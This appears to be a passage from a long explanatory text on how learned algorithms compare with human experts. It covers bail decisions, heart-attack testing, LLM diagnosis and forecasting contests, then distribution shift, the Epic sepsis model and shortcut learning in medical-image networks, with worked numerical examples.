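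Rambachan finds that using an algorithm only where judges make systematic mistakes improves on their current decisions. Replacing judges everywhere is less clearly an improvement, because the algorithm would also replace their good decisions and the result depends on how society values the two kinds of error.

In a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court randomly varied whether the judge saw the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine facts about the defendant. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) that the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them less accurate.

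This is consistent with the New York results, because the score was much simpler than the algorithm Kleinberg and colleagues trained on local data. It shows that an algorithm's advantage over judges in one court's records can't justify replacing judges with a different tool elsewhere.

### Testing for heart attacks

Doctors in emergency departments decide which patients to test for a blocked artery. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained an algorithm to predict the test results and compared its predictions with doctors' choices.

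Unnecessary tests are fairly easy to identify, because every tested patient has a result. Doctors tested many patients whose predicted risk was low, and few of these tests led to useful treatment. Untested patients have no result, so the researchers looked at what happened to them afterward. Many patients with a high predicted risk went home untested and then had heart attacks or other serious heart problems, or died, within weeks.

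The doctors might still have had good reasons not to test some high-risk patients, such as knowing that a patient was too frail for surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded patients with certain serious illnesses to reduce this problem. They also compared shifts, since doctors test more patients on some shifts than on others for reasons unrelated to who comes in. High-risk patients who arrived during high-testing shifts were less likely to die, while low-risk patients gained no clear benefit. If doctors had been skipping only the high-risk patients who wouldn't benefit, extra testing should not have reduced deaths among high-risk patients.

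A 2019 version of the study, which used a large national sample, estimated that 52.6 per cent of the expensive tests were wasted. About 43 per cent of the possible gain from better decisions would have come from testing patients doctors had missed. A hospital that simply cut testing would therefore avoid some waste but miss more heart attacks.

The doctors also made consistent errors, giving too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, especially chest pain, and using too few of the facts that predict risk. Here the records contained enough cases for a complicated rule to predict better than a simple one.

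The study counted a test as useful if doctors then opened the artery or operated. Some of those treatments may have been unnecessary, so this measure may overstate the tests' value.

### When the recorded outcome stands in for the real one

A proxy is an outcome used in place of the one people care about. In a well-known case, US health systems used a program to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict medical spending, which is easier to measure.

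*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that helped identify patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, because the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

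The program predicted spending accurately for both groups, so testing those predictions would not have revealed the error. The researchers detected it only because they also had a direct measure of illness. More data or a better learner would have reproduced the error, because it came from choosing spending as the target.

### Language models and physicians

Language models now often do better than doctors at diagnosing written cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Microsoft, 2025) tested a system built around OpenAI's o3 on 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a short description of each case and chose which questions to ask and which tests to order. It correctly diagnosed about 80 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a group of practising physicians.

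The doctors could not consult colleagues, search engines or reference books, although they would normally do so at work if they suspected a rare disease. The journal also chooses unusual cases, and every patient in them is ill. The test therefore could not show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. The test is good evidence that the system can solve difficult diagnostic puzzles, but much weaker evidence that it would have a fourfold advantage over doctors in a clinic.

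Peter Brodeur and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary practice in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, a 2024 paper that they later extended with real patients. They gave o1 the records of nearly 80 people who had come to a Boston emergency department. Using only what was known when each patient arrived, o1 named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about two-thirds of cases. Two experienced physicians reading the same records did so in about half.

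This comparison used messy records from patients who were not chosen for having interesting cases. But the doctors could not see or examine the patients, which favoured a system that only reads text. An emergency doctor also has to decide who needs treatment immediately, and may do so before knowing the diagnosis.

In a 2026 clinic study, Google's medical chatbot AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text before their appointments. The report, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic*, compared AMIE's suggestions with records from eight weeks later. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 per cent of cases. Assessors who didn't know which suggestions were AMIE's and which were the doctors' rated the two sets of diagnoses similar in overall quality, but considered the doctors' treatment plans more practical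 and better value for money.

The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without AMIE, so it can't show whether the system improved anyone's health. Its mixed result still fits the difference between the tasks, because a diagnosis depends largely on written medical knowledge, while a practical plan also depends on the particular patient and clinic.

### Forecasting contests

People and machines can compete on more equal terms when they forecast public events, because nobody knows the answer in advance and both can use the same news. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus is a website where people and programs forecast events. The cup had hundreds of entrants, and AI systems also finished second and fifth. The questions included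 the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak.

Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Like most such systems, these use general language models to search for and weigh information, which an AI can do much faster than a person. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents to answer one question.

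The author nevertheless compares such contests to exhibition matches. The entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the best score among hundreds is usually partly due to luck, as with Seldin's archers. The Cup's questions also cover only about four months.

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero would mean a tie:

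| Period | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is logarithmic. On yes-or-no questions, −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did, such as 49 per cent instead of 60. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, but four of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every bot.

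The Forecasting Research Institute runs the ForecastBench benchmark. Its July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

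Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. It also cited professional forecasters' large leads over AI on Metaculus, but those leads date from 2024 and 2025 and had nearly disappeared by spring 2026.

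The more serious objection is that a system can do well on market questions by copying the market price. GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, gave forecasts that correlated almost perfectly with the prices it was given. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the prices available to them. By 11 August, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of comparisons. The two that came close were Cassi's system and the median superforecaster. The tie on these questions is therefore weak evidence that either can identify where a market is wrong.

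Live contests avoid a problem with earlier claims of parity. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) explains that those claims often came from questions whose answers were already public. The answer may have been in a model's training data or in a misdated search result, and telling the model to ignore that information doesn't work well.

Forecasts are also less useful for decisions if they don't cover the effects of each option. A government choosing between policing policies needs a forecast of crime under each one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts expected newer systems to be better, but still behind the best human forecasters.

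An accurate forecast of what follows an action may not show what effect the action has. If cities tend to hire more police when crime is rising, a forecaster could correctly predict more crime in cities that hire them, even though the extra police reduce crime. Bail judges and doctors face the same difficulty, because the defendants judges release differ from those they jail, and doctors test only some of their patients.

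## What happens when the environment changes

A learned policy can stop working when its environment changes. An algorithm that ranks New York defendants well may rank them badly after a change in policing, because the guarantees for learned rules assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. When the distributions differ, researchers call it a distribution shift. A user's options depend on which part of the distribution has changed.

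### Kinds of shift

Let x be what a system observes, such as a patient's symptoms, and let y be the outcome it has to predict, such as whether she has flu. The frequency of each combination can be split up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a bank learns from middle-aged customers how income and debts predict whether someone repays a loan, and then starts lending to students. Its new customers have lower incomes, but someone with a given income and debts is as likely to repay as before.

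In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. Flu is rarer in summer, but the people who catch it have the same symptoms. The walker who moved to a dry town also faced label shift, because rain became rarer while the clouds stayed as informative as before.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same observation means something different. A nod means yes in France but traditionally means no in Bulgaria. Google Flu Trends had a similar problem when news reports led healthy people to search for flu, because a given number of searches then meant less flu.

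Sometimes the policy itself changes the distribution, because people react to it. A satnav that sends every driver down a quiet road makes that road busy. Retraining on the new traffic data may not help, since the satnav could then send everyone back to the main road and make that busy instead.

### When the outcome becomes rarer

Suppose a test detects 90 per cent of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). A specialist clinic gives it to 1,000 patients, of whom 20 per cent are ill. The test raises 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, so 69 per cent of its alarms are right. A screening programme gives the same test to 1,000 people, of whom 2 per cent are ill. The test now raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 16 per cent of its alarms are right.

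The test gives the correct result for 90 per cent of people in both places. But a doctor who keeps assuming that each positive result is 69 per cent likely to be correct will treat many healthy people.

If she knows the new prevalence, she can correct for it without retraining. An alarm multiplies the odds of illness by 0.9/0.1, or 9. In the clinic, the odds go from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69 per cent. In the screening programme, they go from 1:49 to 9:49, or about 16 per cent.

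If she doesn't know the prevalence, she can estimate it from the share of people who set off an alarm:

alarm rate = 0.9 × prevalence + 0.1 × (1 − prevalence)

An alarm rate of 11.6 per cent implies a prevalence of 2 per cent only under pure label shift. If the false-alarm rate had doubled to 20 per cent at the same prevalence, the alarm rate would be 21.4 per cent, and the formula would wrongly attribute the extra false alarms to a rise in prevalence to 14 per cent.

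### Reweighting the training examples

Importance weighting is the standard correction for covariate shift. It counts each training example according to how much more common such cases are in the new environment:

weight(x) = P_new(x) / P_training(x)

Suppose 800 of the bank's 1,000 past customers were middle-aged and 200 were students, and its new customers will be 20 per cent middle-aged and 80 per cent students. Its rule is wrong about 5 per cent of middle-aged customers and 20 per cent of students, so its average error is 8 per cent on past customers but will be 17 per cent on new ones. If each middle-aged customer counts as 0.25 of a case and each student as 4, the weighted average over past customers is also 17 per cent. The bank can use these weights to predict the new error before lending to anyone, or to train a new rule that prioritises accuracy on students.

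The weights make the estimate noisier because it now depends mostly on 200 students. A common measure of the remaining information is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 308, so the 1,000 weighted cases provide about as much information as that many unweighted ones.

If none of the bank's past customers were students, it would have no student records to reweight. Weighting also fails if the relation between x and y has changed, for example because parents help students repay. The weights are hard to estimate for photographs or text because almost every x is unique. Weighting may also make little difference to a large network that fits every training example exactly, because it has no training errors to reweight.

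### A bound with a term nobody can check

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a more general guarantee in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For any rule that answers yes-or-no questions,

error on new cases ≤ error on training distribution + D + λ

D is the largest difference, across all pairs of candidate rules, between how often the two rules disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. λ is the lowest sum of errors on the training and new distributions that any single candidate can achieve. If the training error is 5 per cent, D is 10 points and λ is 2 points, the error on new cases is at most 17 per cent.

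The proof compares the chosen rule with the best joint rule, the candidate with the lowest total error. On new cases, the chosen rule can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most D more often on new cases than on training cases. On training cases, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding D to these errors gives the bound.

Estimating D requires only unlabelled inputs, because we can see whether two rules disagree about a case without knowing the right answer. But λ depends on the right answers to the new cases. Suppose a system learns to read nods in Paris and then moves to Sofia, where people nod in exactly the same way but mean the opposite. The training error and D are both zero, yet the system is wrong every time. Any rule that is right about a nod in one city is wrong about it in the other, so λ is 100 points. No amount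 of unlabelled video from Sofia would show this, so somebody has to find out what at least a few of the people meant.

### Accuracy on the line

Bounds of this kind limit how far accuracy can fall without predicting the actual drop. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports a much more regular pattern. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from old statistical methods to the neural networks of the time, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar cases against its accuracy on shifted ones.

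Some of their tests came from *WILDS*, a collection of real-world shifts introduced by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020). In one, models trained to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013 had to classify images from 2016 to 2018. In another, models had to identify animals photographed by automatic cameras in new locations.

On most of these tests, when each model's accuracy on new cases was plotted against its accuracy on familiar ones, the models lay close to a straight line once the researchers had stretched the scales near 0 and 100 per cent. For the satellite images, the line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation between models. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data usually moved it along the line. Models that did better on familiar cases also did better on new ones, but a gap remained between their accuracy on the two.

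The main exception is a medical task in which models had to find tumour tissue in images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The test images came from a hospital that had supplied no training data and that stained and scanned its slides differently. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on images from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. A hospital that chose the model with the best published score could therefore get one that fails on its own slides.

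*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels and irrelevant features can together be enough to make the line slope downwards, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar cases have lower accuracy when the environment changes. A model can fit wrongly labelled examples by using irrelevant details. This may do little harm on similar cases but cause errors when those details change.

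*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows how to estimate accuracy in a new environment without new labels, using how often pairs of networks give the same answer. When accuracy in the new environment is linearly related to accuracy in the original one, agreement tends to follow a similar line. But this check can't detect every change in meaning. Networks that had all learned in Paris that a nod means yes would still agree with each other in Sofia, where a nod can mean no, even when they were wrong.

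These experiments are hard to repeat with the leading models of 2025 and 2026 because developers rarely publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell which cases are new to a model. Tests built around new material have had mixed results. Recent systems improved quickly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and by summer 2026 the best bots nearly tied with professional forecasters on events that happened after the models' training. The models in the football test lost money, though distribution shift was not their only difficulty.

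### Does very broad training data remove shift?

Broad training data can remove covariate shift if it includes enough cases like the new ones. For example, a model trained only on *The Wall Street Journal* faces a shift when applied to Twitter posts, but a model trained on both does not. Miller and colleagues found that first training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, changed the line for the animal photographs but not for the satellite images, and did not make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable.

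Broad training data helps less with label shift. People write more about plane crashes than about safe landings, so how often an event appears in a large collection of text can differ greatly from how often it happens in any particular workplace. A user can partly correct this by stating the real frequencies in the prompt, and GPT-4o usually combined stated odds with evidence correctly in the bingo-cage problems.

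Concept shift remains whenever the world changes after the training data end. If a country changes its tax thresholds, a model's training text may contain thousands of correct statements of the old thresholds and none of the new ones. A model that can search may avoid giving the old thresholds, but only if it looks up the current ones.

Breadth also makes the remaining shift harder to recognise. A hospital buying a tumour detector can ask which hospitals supplied the images and compare their patients with its own. Users of a general language model can't make that comparison because they don't have a sample of its training inputs, which they would need to calculate D or an importance weight. The model may also sound just as fluent and confident about a case unlike anything in its training data.

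### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a program that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such scores by the AUROC, which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of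 sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were right.

A difference in sepsis rates could make alerts less reliable, as in the screening example, but could not by itself lower the AUROC. The AUROC compares patients who have sepsis with patients who don't, regardless of how many are in each group.

Part of the drop came from defining sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used definitions closer to official ones and left out scores calculated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

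Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing matters, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 with only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 with only the scores from before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture. The model may therefore have relied largely on the doctors' suspicions, a shortcut that is no use for warning them.

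The 0.47 probably understates the model's performance somewhat. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the period they examined. Most patients with sepsis had only a few hours before doctors acted, whereas many others had several days to reach a high score. Early scores were also based on fewer test results.

The COVID-19 pandemic suddenly changed the environment in which hospitals were using a sepsis model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent as hospitals cancelled routine operations, yet the model's daily alerts rose by 43 per cent. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. The study didn't measure accuracy, and many of the alerts may have been correct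 because the remaining patients were sicker. The higher alert rate therefore shows that something changed, but not whether the model became less accurate.

Accuracy also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65, but chance explained almost none of the variation between their results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in patients who are already very ill.

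### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible learner and an international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. It beat the old version at all four. This table gives the results when each system's alert threshold is set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases:

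| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

Alerts were less reliable at Michigan than at MetroHealth because the false-alarm rate was about four times as high. Under pure label shift, they would have been more reliable, because sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan. With MetroHealth's false-alarm rate, about 39 per cent of Michigan's alerts would have been right instead of 13 per cent. The last row also shows why a hospital shouldn't copy another's threshold.

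Some of this difference may come from easy cases. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Most patients in the study went home from the emergency department without being admitted, and a model can easily give such patients low scores. MetroHealth also had many short visits, which may have raised the model's AUROC there.

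Staff in the four-system study saw the alerts, which created another difficulty. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and taken a culture, among other criteria, so an alert could appear correct partly because it had prompted these orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

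Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. They trained the model on local records from early 2023, tested it between March and August 2024, and found no decline in accuracy during the test. This is fairly good evidence that a locally trained model can stay accurate for at least a year or so, but it doesn't show how accurate the model would be in another pandemic.

A model with mediocre accuracy can still improve decisions. *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Siwicki) describes a MetroHealth study, published soon after the critical Michigan paper, in which Epic's warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. Even when most alerts are false, an alert can help if it makes someone examine a patient sooner. Its value depends on what staff do with it, which an AUROC doesn't measure.

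### Predicting other people's gambles

A shift can also occur between two experiments that seem to measure the same thing. Psychologists often ask people to choose between options such as €100 for certain and a 75 per cent chance of €150. Many people prefer the certain €100, even though the gamble has a higher expected payoff, €112.50.

In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks to predict people's choices in choices13k, a dataset of more than 13,000 gambling problems. The networks with the fewest built-in theoretical assumptions predicted best. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths explain in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that the researchers also used this result to develop a theory. They started from prospect theory, in which people feel losses more than gains and overweight rare events. A version in which these tendencies vary with the context predicted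 choices as well as the unconstrained network.

In TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* (2024), Tobias Thomas and colleagues tested whether such results carry over to other data. They trained several kinds of model on several datasets and tested each on the others. They found that some networks that predicted choices13k most accurately failed to predict people's choices in smaller psychological experiments.

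The researchers found a clue in problems where one gamble was clearly better than the other. Online participants in choices13k chose the better gamble less consistently than laboratory participants did. Suppose 90 per cent of laboratory participants pick the better gamble, and online participants are the same except that they choose at random a fifth of the time. Then only 82 per cent of online choices will be for the better gamble (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50). A network trained on the online choices will learn to predict 82 per cent, which will be wrong for the laboratory even when the problem is identical. This is concept shift, because the same problem (x) leads to a different distribution of choices (y).

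To test this explanation, Thomas and colleagues added a model of random decision-making to a network trained on laboratory choices. The combined model predicted the online choices better than any other model not trained on them. This supports the idea that extra randomness caused much of the failure. It doesn't show why online subjects were less consistent, though inattention is one possibility.

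The laboratory data came from a prediction contest. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes CPC18, the later and larger of two such contests. Its 926 participants, mostly students, made 694,500 choices across 270 problems. They faced each problem 25 times and were paid for one choice picked at random. A network trained on these choices has therefore learned how students behave when they repeat a gamble many times, which may differ from how a family makes a one-time decision about whether to buy insurance.

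Even similar laboratory experiments can give different results. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) looked for signs of how many separate rules people use in risky choices. These signs were strongest in CPC18 and much weaker in its predecessor, CPC15, which had the same design of repeated choices with feedback but used different problems and fewer people. They were of intermediate strength in a third experiment, where people made each choice once, without feedback.

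## Learned shortcuts and wrong goals

When the environment changes, a learned policy tends to make the same mistake in the same kind of case, because training rewards any feature that predicts the right answer, whether or not it will keep predicting it.

Suppose a learner has to tell cows from camels. In its training photographs, cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so the background matches the animal 95 per cent of the time. Many animals are partly hidden, so their shape indicates the right answer only 85 per cent of the time. In a new collection, from a region where cows live on dry land and camels graze in meadows, the background matches 10 per cent of the time:

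| Rule | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the background | 95% | 10% |
| Go by the shape | 85% | 85% |

Training selects the background rule. A learner that combines both cues with Bayes' rule also follows the background whenever the cues disagree, if the two animals are equally common and the cues err independently, because the background gives odds of 19 to 1 and the shape less than 6 to 1. The background rule would still be about 95 per cent accurate on new photographs from the original source. Its mistakes are predictable, because it labels every cow on sand a camel.

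Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many separate failures of neural networks are symptoms of one problem, which is that the networks learn shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable connection to the answer. Some researchers call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

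### What networks saw in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1 per cent of the NIH ones. The network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from the same two systems and 0.82 on images from a third system, in Indiana.

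The AUROC of 0.93 was misleading even for the original hospitals. It was 0.81 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.73 within the NIH. The combined figure was higher because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Scoring every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, would give an AUROC of 0.86.

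To find out whether a network could use this rule, the researchers trained one to name the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from both systems. Heat maps showed that it often used a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions could also be used to identify the hospital. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards every time. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they later looked through the images.

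They then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. Pneumonia affected 5 per cent of patients in every set, but its distribution between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC at the same hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
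| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

When knowing which hospital an image came from didn't help predict pneumonia, the network did as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The more the hospital helped predict pneumonia, the better the network scored at its training hospitals, but it did no better elsewhere. This is strong evidence of a shortcut because the amount of data and the overall rate of disease stayed the same. It is less certain that the difference in pneumonia rates between the training hospitals made the networks worse in Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia.

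A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many early systems for detecting the disease in X-rays learned from COVID-19 images from one source and images of healthy or otherwise ill patients from another, so any feature that identified the source also identified the diagnosis. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach with 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and more than 112,000 other images from the NIH. The resulting networks did very well on held-back images but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

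The researchers used several methods to find out what the networks had learned. Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the edges of the image or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. A second kind of network, trained to make negative images look positive and vice versa, altered the lungs but also added and removed these letters. The researchers also swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

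Other explanations for the lost accuracy did not fit. Simpler models lost as much accuracy as the networks, and the networks lost as much when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Training only on images from the Valencia region didn't help. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked, reported that hospitals were unlikely to have used these models widely.

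Testing a network at another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. For example, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex equally well in both collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a cue and still pass the test. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that detects the tube could do well at every hospital, but it would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

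Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast. It found both in a collection assembled by computer scientists and neither in three curated by medical professionals. But those tests did not cover other cues, such as the letters.

### Equal on the test, different in use

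In the cow example, one rule scores higher on the test. If the background had matched only 85 per cent of the time, both rules would have scored 85 per cent, and the learner would have kept one of them by chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

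In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network that differed only in the random numbers used during training. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the pixelated results followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones.

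Underspecification explains the differences between copies here, but not the 56-point drop they shared. If all copies fail in the same way, the training data probably reward the wrong feature. If only some fail, a developer can test the copies on difficult cases and keep a good one.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease. The versions performed about the same on photographs from the four camera types used in training, but varied more on photographs from a fifth. Two versions almost equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras gave clearly different risk estimates on the new one. The test included only 287 photographs from the new camera, but the researchers judged the extra variation too large to be due to the small sample.

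### Why learners prefer some features

Networks can rely on a shortcut even when a better feature is present. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Harshay Shah and colleagues in which every image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so a network could get every answer right using either half. All the networks relied entirely on the digit, and changing the vehicle made no difference.

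Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, the more predictive feature was right 90 per cent of the time, while the shortcut feature was right 85 per cent of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks showed a stronger bias. Simple linear models showed little of this bias.

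The researchers found the same bias with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the circle was the less reliable cue but took up more of the picture. This may help explain why networks often use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference for simple features by treating learning as compression. The learner chooses the rule with the lowest total cost:

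total cost = bits to describe the rule + number of examples × average bits to record each answer, given the rule

Suppose this time that shape is right 95 per cent of the time and background 85 per cent, but that the shape rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe. Recording each answer takes about 0.29 bits with the shape rule and 0.61 with the background rule, so the shape rule saves 0.32 bits per photograph. It takes about 31,000 photographs for those savings to make up for the longer description, and with fewer the learner uses the background rule as a shortcut.

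More data can also do harm, because with enough examples a network benefits from learning complicated cues that hold only in the training environments, such as the watermark each source puts on its photographs. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the networks switched from one feature to another in the predicted order. The preference for simplicity that helps large networks generalise can therefore lead them to a shortcut or steer them away from one, depending on whether the shortcut is simpler than the intended feature.

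### Balancing the data

Photographs that break the pattern weaken a shortcut. If more than about 22 per cent of the original training photographs had random backgrounds, which fit the pattern half the time, shape would be a better cue than background.

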